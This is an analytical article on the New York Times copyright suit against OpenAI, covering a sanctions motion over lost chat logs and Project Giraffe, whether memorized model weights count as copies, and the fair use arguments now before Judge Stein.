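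The News Plaintiffs also accuse OpenAI of deleting billions of conversations after the Times sued, and of continuing to do so after Judge Wang ordered it on 13 May 2025 to preserve them. They say it made tens of billions more unsearchable by compressing them. On its page about the lawsuit, OpenAI says it resisted the order to protect users, since it would have had to keep chats that people had chosen to delete. If people who used ChatGPT to get round a paywall deleted their chats more often than others, the surviving logs would understate regurgitation, but neither side has published evidence on whether they did.

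### Project Giraffe and the motion for sanctions

On 9 July 2026 the plaintiffs asked the court to punish OpenAI for all this, and for concealing that it could search its own data. The motion centres on Project Giraffe, OpenAI's internal work on regurgitation, which the News Plaintiffs trace to May 2022, before ChatGPT existed. They say Giraffe's staff built tools to find publishers' articles in the training data, to strip personal details from conversations, and to test for regurgitation. By June 2023 OpenAI had a store of 78 million conversations with those details removed. Together with a second store of 10 million, these are apparently the 88 million logs in the March order.

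The plaintiffs contrast this with what OpenAI had told the court. In September 2024 its lawyers said that it did not "currently have tools" to search the training data efficiently. In May 2025 Vincent Monaco, an OpenAI employee, declared that the company had no mechanism for searching a large set of logs for specific content, and that building even a first version would take considerable engineering time. The plaintiffs say that Monaco contradicted those statements when they questioned him under oath a second time, in April 2026. Judge Wang had ordered that session after finding that OpenAI's objections had "impeded, delayed and frustrated" the first. The claim that OpenAI deliberately misled the court is still an allegation. Ian Crosby, the Times's lead lawyer, told The New York Times (2026) that OpenAI had lied.

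In its mid-August reply, OpenAI accused the publishers of trying to "rewrite history" and of seeking an "end run around proving their case", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026). OpenAI said it had spent hundreds of hours and millions of dollars on one of the largest and most complex productions of evidence in American litigation. It also called its conduct routine for a hard-fought case and accused the plaintiffs of mischaracterizing events, according to *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs’ Discovery Sanctions Motion* (Mealey's, 2026).

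The plaintiffs' motion also records earlier, more specific answers from OpenAI. OpenAI had said that the Giraffe tool did not do what the plaintiffs were asking for, and that the project's analysis addressed a different but closely related question. It described the 78 million conversations as incomplete, unrepresentative, and copied from the same body of data as the 20 million. In May 2026 it added that the plaintiffs had been able to inspect the 78 million since April 2025. The plaintiffs reply that this makes no sense, because OpenAI had spent months opposing the production of those conversations.

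OpenAI rightly argues that searching a prepared store of 78 million conversations is a much smaller job than searching tens of billions of compressed ones. This helps defend its statement that it could not search "all its outputs", but it helps less with Monaco's declaration, because 78 million conversations is still a large set. The public motion blacks out the results of OpenAI's internal Giraffe tests, so outsiders cannot compare them with the rates in its brief.

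The plaintiffs want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million conversations. They also want it to treat as established that ChatGPT's logs show "substantial and systematic" grounding on and regurgitation of their articles, to forbid OpenAI from arguing otherwise, to instruct the jury accordingly, and to award them costs. If the court agreed, OpenAI could no longer rely on its figure of 24 in 20 million. The finding that replaced it would be a penalty for OpenAI's conduct rather than the result of a new measurement. The plaintiffs' own experts found similarly low rates.

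Judge Wang had already put off a decision on sanctions in March. The July motion was still pending on 4 September, according to PPC Land, and OpenAI's list of case events, which has entries up to 30 October, shows no ruling on it. In their own request for summary judgment, the publishers press their claims about outputs only against Microsoft. They say those claims are not ripe against OpenAI until the court decides the July motion.

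## What does memorization mean for copyright and fair use?

The Times accuses OpenAI of copying its articles for training, keeping copies in its models' weights, and showing copies to users. A court could accept any one of these accusations and reject the others, and memorization matters differently to each.

Memorization is only circumstantial evidence that OpenAI copied articles for training, and the publishers now have more direct proof because they have inspected OpenAI's datasets. According to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*, the publishers say OpenAI obtained a research collection of more than 1.8 million Times articles from 1987 to 2007, under a licence limited to non-commercial work on language. OpenAI replies that it did not fine-tune GPT-3 on that collection and that it used a blocklist to filter out the publishers' sites, according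 to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). A low regurgitation rate doesn't refute the accusation of copying, since OpenAI may have copied an article in full even if no prompt can recover it.

Memorization explains how ChatGPT could output a copy of an article, but the publisher still has to show that it did. The accusation that the model's weights contain a copy depends entirely on memorization, because a model that has memorized nothing from an article contains nothing that a court could call a copy of it.

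### Whether the weights are a copy

The US Copyright Act defines copies as material objects in which a work is fixed "by any method now known ...". People must be able to perceive or reproduce the work from the object, if necessary "with the aid of a machine or device".

Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that a model containing memorized text fits this definition of a copy. The weights are stored on a disk, which is a material object. Training fixed the text there, and anyone who runs the model on a suitable prompt can get it back. People can't find the text by reading the weights, just as they can't hear a song by reading the bytes of an MP3 file. On this argument, a model is a copy only of what it has memorized, so GPT-4 could be a copy of the article about Russian bounties without being a copy of everything in its training data.

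The usual reply, that weights store only statistical patterns, doesn't explain the long continuations in Exhibit J. A better reply is that a model may reproduce a passage only rarely. Researchers count a passage as extracted if it appears once in a thousand tries, and a judge might doubt that a work is "fixed" in a model that produces it so rarely. That doubt is much weaker for a passage that appears in half of all tries, so a court that accepted Cooper and Grimmelmann's argument would have to decide how reliably a model must reproduce a text before the model counts as a copy.

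Two European courts reached opposite results within a week of each other in November 2025. In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, a German music rights society sued over the lyrics of nine well-known songs, which ChatGPT had reproduced in response to simple requests. The Munich Regional Court held that the models' weights contained the lyrics and that storing them there was itself a reproduction under copyright law. Germany's exception for text and data mining did not protect OpenAI, because it covers copying a text to analyse it but does not cover keeping the text in the model. The court also held OpenAI, not its users, responsible for the outputs. The ruling was a first-instance judgment, open to appeal.

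In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, the English High Court considered the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty had dropped its main claims about training, for lack of evidence that the training took place in Britain. It argued instead that the model itself was an "infringing copy" that Stability had imported. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith held that an intangible thing could be an infringing copy, but that this model was not one, because it did not store Getty's photographs. In December 2025, she gave Getty permission to appeal on that point.

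The courts disagree less than their results suggest. The Munich judges inferred that the model contained the lyrics because its outputs matched them. Getty argued that a model could be an infringing copy because of how Stability had made it, whether or not it contained Getty's photographs. Exhibit J puts the Times much closer to GEMA's position on the facts, though neither ruling binds an American court.

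If the weights are infringing copies, a court can order their destruction, and the Times asked in its complaint for models that incorporate its work to be destroyed. But a copy infringes only if no defence excuses it, so the next question is whether fair use does.

### Purpose, and the nature of the work

A judge deciding fair use weighs four factors: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the copied work, the amount copied, and the effect on the work's market or value. Purpose and market effect usually matter most.

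To assess the purpose of a use, courts ask whether it is transformative, meaning that it adds something new or serves a different end from the original. OpenAI argues that the publishers wrote their articles to engage readers, while it used them to extract facts and patterns of language. It relies on two California rulings from June 2025, both in cases that book authors brought. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup called the technology "among the most transformative many of us will see in our lifetimes". In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria saw "no serious question" that Meta's purpose was transformative.

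Neither judge had anything like Exhibit J before him. Judge Alsup assumed, for the sake of argument, that Anthropic's models retained compressed copies of the authors' books, and still found the training fair. He compared the models to a reader who memorizes the classics and then writes something new. He also noted that the authors did not allege that any infringing text had reached users, and said their case would be different if it had. Judge Chhabria relied on testimony that Meta's models would not produce more than 50 tokens of any plaintiff's book, even when an expert tried to force them. Cooper and colleagues later found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized almost none of *Sandman Slim*, by the plaintiff Richard Kadrey, but much of the first *Harry Potter* novel, whose owner could have brought Judge Chhabria very different evidence.

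Judge Alsup's comparison with a human reader also has a weakness. Copyright law treats text stored on a disk as a copy, but not text held in a person's memory, and a company can duplicate a disk as often as it likes. His reasoning is stronger if it rests mainly on the fact that the public never received the text.

According to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026), the publishers argue that OpenAI's purpose was the same as theirs, to deliver news to readers. They cite *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith*, a 2023 Supreme Court decision about a silkscreen portrait based on a photograph. Under that decision, a use that shares the original's purpose needs a particular justification. The publishers say OpenAI and Microsoft have none, because the companies' own experts admit that the models did not need news articles to learn general patterns.

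The publishers gained a precedent on 29 September 2026, when the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit ruled against ROSS Intelligence. ROSS had trained a rival search tool on case summaries from the legal database Westlaw, and the court held that this was not fair use. But ROSS's tool found existing court opinions for lawyers and did not write new text. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (The Rio Times, November 2026) reports that the court distinguished the tool from generative AI, and PayAuthors reports that OpenAI makes the same distinction. The ruling does not bind Judge Stein, because he sits in the Second Circuit.

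Regurgitation weakens one part of OpenAI's argument about purpose. OpenAI says its copying was justified because it served the public "without allowing public access to the copy", a phrase from a 2025 Second Circuit decision. Every regurgitated passage is an exception to that claim. But the exceptions occur in roughly one conversation in 830,000, so they are weak evidence of why OpenAI trained the models.

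On the nature of the works, OpenAI stresses that news is factual and that some of the articles, such as a television schedule for the 1976 Winter Olympics, have little or no copyright protection. Courts allow more copying from factual works than from fiction. But copyright protects the wording of a news article, though not its facts, and regurgitation reproduces that wording. The factual nature of news therefore helps OpenAI defend a summary of the Times's investigation into taxi loans much more than it helps defend the several hundred words of the investigation reproduced in Exhibit J.

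### Comparing 4.4 per cent with 16

Training uses whole articles, which would normally count against OpenAI, but the judges in *Bartz* and *Kadrey* accepted copying entire books as reasonable for the purpose. The Second Circuit, whose decisions do bind Judge Stein, took a similar approach in *Authors Guild v. Google* (*Google Books*, 2015). Google had scanned millions of books so that people could search them and see short snippets. The court held that the amount Google copied mattered less than the amount it made available to the public as a possible substitute for the books.

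OpenAI bases its main numerical argument on the Google Books case, which Google won even though the plaintiffs had recovered up to 16 per cent of a book through repeated searches. OpenAI says the publishers' experts extracted less than 4.4 per cent of the average article, counting only articles from which they recovered some text.

But the 16 per cent was the most that Google's opponents could assemble from a book, while OpenAI's figure is an average. If the models reproduced one article in 70 completely and 3 per cent of each of the others, the average would still be 4.4 per cent. OpenAI's figures imply that the experts recovered text from at most 157,000 Times articles. At that maximum, one in 70 would be about 2,200 complete articles. Nothing suggests that the true number is so high, but the average alone cannot rule it out.

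GPT-4 also reproduced longer continuous passages than Google showed. In Exhibit J, it wrote more than 300 words in a row that matched a Times article. Google's snippets were about three lines long, and Google permanently withheld one snippet on every page and one page in every ten, so even weeks of searching produced only scattered fragments. Google also turned snippets off for dictionaries, cookbooks and books of short poems, where a single snippet might be all a reader wanted. A news article is closer to those than to a novel, since its first few sentences often contain the main point.

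OpenAI can fairly reply that Google meant to show people pieces of the books, whereas OpenAI trains its models to refuse such requests. The 4.4 per cent also leaves out most articles, which yielded nothing. And a percentage of a news story is far less text than the same percentage of a book. For a 100,000-word book, 16 per cent is 16,000 words, against about 35 words from a typical article. But Google set its limits in advance and could guarantee them, while OpenAI's filter catches only passages OpenAI thought to list.

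So the comparison supports OpenAI for the typical article in the archive, but not much for the articles that the models reproduced at length. For those, Google's 16 per cent should be compared with the largest share that anyone recovered from a single article.

### Harm to the market

The Second Circuit held in *Google Books* that "some loss of sales" is not enough to defeat fair use. The copy must compete significantly with the original. OpenAI argues that regurgitation is too rare to compete in this way, and that nobody turns to ChatGPT to read old newspapers. It cites its paid expert, the economist Avi Goldfarb, who compared individual users' habits and found that people who started using ChatGPT did not visit the publishers' sites less. OpenAI adds that the Times passed its goal of 12 million subscribers in 2025.

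The publishers answer that fair use is a defence, so OpenAI has to prove that there was no harm. Kint (2026), in *AI's promise does not justify using any means to build it*, objects that a company's overall growth is not evidence about the market for particular works. Kint runs a trade association for publishers, but the objection is sound, because the Times might have grown faster without ChatGPT. It doesn't refute Goldfarb's study, which compares users instead of company totals. OpenAI says that the publishers' experts criticized that study without producing one of their own. Much of the publishers' evidence is blacked out, including figures that they say show people clicking through to their sites less often from Microsoft's Copilot than from ordinary Bing search.

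The publishers also claim two harms that don't depend on regurgitation. One is lost licence fees. AI companies pay for news, and PPC Land notes that the Times has sued three of them while licensing its work to a fourth. In *Kadrey*, Judge Chhabria rejected this kind of harm as circular, because a company owes a fee for training only if training without permission is unlawful.

The other is market dilution, the idea that large amounts of machine-written text will crowd out human work even if it copies no sentences. The publishers calculate that generating a million 500-word articles would cost about $6,800 at OpenAI's published prices. Judge Chhabria endorsed the theory and suggested that news might be especially vulnerable, but he ruled for Meta because the authors suing it had almost no evidence of dilution. Judge Alsup rejected the theory, saying that authors might as well complain about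 schools that teach children to write. OpenAI (2026) argues that the law recognizes neither dilution nor lost training fees as harm, in a brief filed in the book authors' case that its news brief relies on.

Axios reports that the Times argues both California rulings differ from its case because the authors who sued there did not show that the models' outputs competed with their books. Regurgitation would be the clearest example of such competition, but the conversation logs contain very little regurgitation. The publishers' case on market harm therefore rests mainly on licensing, dilution and answers that draw on fetched articles.

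### What Judge Stein has decided

Judge Stein of the Southern District of New York has used Exhibit J in one ruling, *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation* (4 April 2025). OpenAI and Microsoft had asked him to dismiss a claim of contributory infringement, under which they would be liable for helping users to infringe. They cited an older case in which the only infringer a legal publisher could identify was its own lawyer, who had recreated its books for the lawsuit. Judge Stein rejected the comparison with the Times's consultant. He held that more than 100 pages of examples, together with allegations of "widely publicized" copying by users, made it plausible that users had infringed. At that stage he had to assume that the publishers' allegations were true, so he did not find that anyone had obtained an article in this way.

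That claim is no longer part of the case. In *Cox v. Sony* (2026), the Supreme Court held that contributory liability requires intent. Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *How courts are starting to apply Cox* explains that a plaintiff can show intent only if the defendant actively encouraged infringement or offered a service with no substantial lawful use. The publishers gave up their theory that OpenAI and Microsoft had materially contributed to infringement, and Judge Stein permanently dismissed it in August 2026, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* (2026). He also refused to let the Times and the Daily News group add new theories of contributory infringement against Microsoft, and he dismissed their trademark dilution claims. The publishers must now show that OpenAI and Microsoft themselves infringed.

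The April opinion also addressed the Center for Investigative Reporting's complaint about bullet-point summaries of its articles. Judge Stein held that the summaries did not infringe because they differed from the originals in style, tone, length and sentence structure. OpenAI cites this as a rejection of the claim that its models infringe by summarizing facts. However, the ruling applied only to one publisher's examples, and its reasoning does not protect an output that repeats an article's sentences.

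He reached a different result for fiction in October 2025, finding that a jury could consider some ChatGPT outputs substantially similar to the authors' books (Hussain and Gordils, *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation*, 2025). He expressly took no view on whether those outputs were fair use. In December he also let Ziff Davis's claims about outputs proceed (Barry Sookman, *Ziff Davis v OpenAI key copyright litigation ruling*, 2025). None of these rulings decides whether the weights are a copy or whether training was fair use.

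### The arguments now before him

The publishers ask for judgment on copying at five stages: acquisition, training, grounding, outputs, and one whose description is blacked out. Kint infers that the hidden stage concerns copies passing between OpenAI and Microsoft. If he is right, those copies may include the models themselves, which would put the dispute over the weights directly before Judge Stein.

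The federal government supports OpenAI on training. In its *Statement of Interest of the United States* (1 September 2026), the US Department of Justice argues that a court must judge each use of a work separately. It accepts that an output may not be transformative if the model "reconstructs and disseminates" an original article. But it says that such outputs have no bearing on whether training was fair, and that a "tiny sliver" of them could not justify a remedy that shuts training down. It also rejects Judge Chhabria's dilution theory, arguing that by the same logic Joan Didion would have owed Ernest Hemingway money for everything she published, because she had taught herself to write by typing out his stories.

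The government describes three stages (acquisition, training and output), which are harder to keep separate for memorized text because training creates the stored copy and an output reveals it. The government's best answer is that a copy nobody can read does not replace the original. That answer fits GPT-4, which the public can reach only through OpenAI's software, better than it fits a model whose weights anyone can download.

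Each side opposed the other's motions on 23 October. The publishers want statutory damages for each article. PayAuthors reports that OpenAI disputes this, as well as the ownership and registration of millions of the works.

Judge Stein accepted 56 briefs from outsiders on 6 November, according to *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026). The Association of American Publishers and ProPublica back the plaintiffs, while the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the American Library Association back OpenAI and Microsoft. In its brief supporting OpenAI, the Computer and Communications Industry Association describes the works as "not copied to be consumed or distributed", a premise that regurgitation puts in question. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, supports neither side. Rijo reports that it considers training probably fair, but not ChatGPT's practice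 of fetching web pages and reproducing them in its answers.

OpenAI and Microsoft have both asked for oral argument. Hendrix said on 11 November that Judge Stein would "soon take up" the fair use question.
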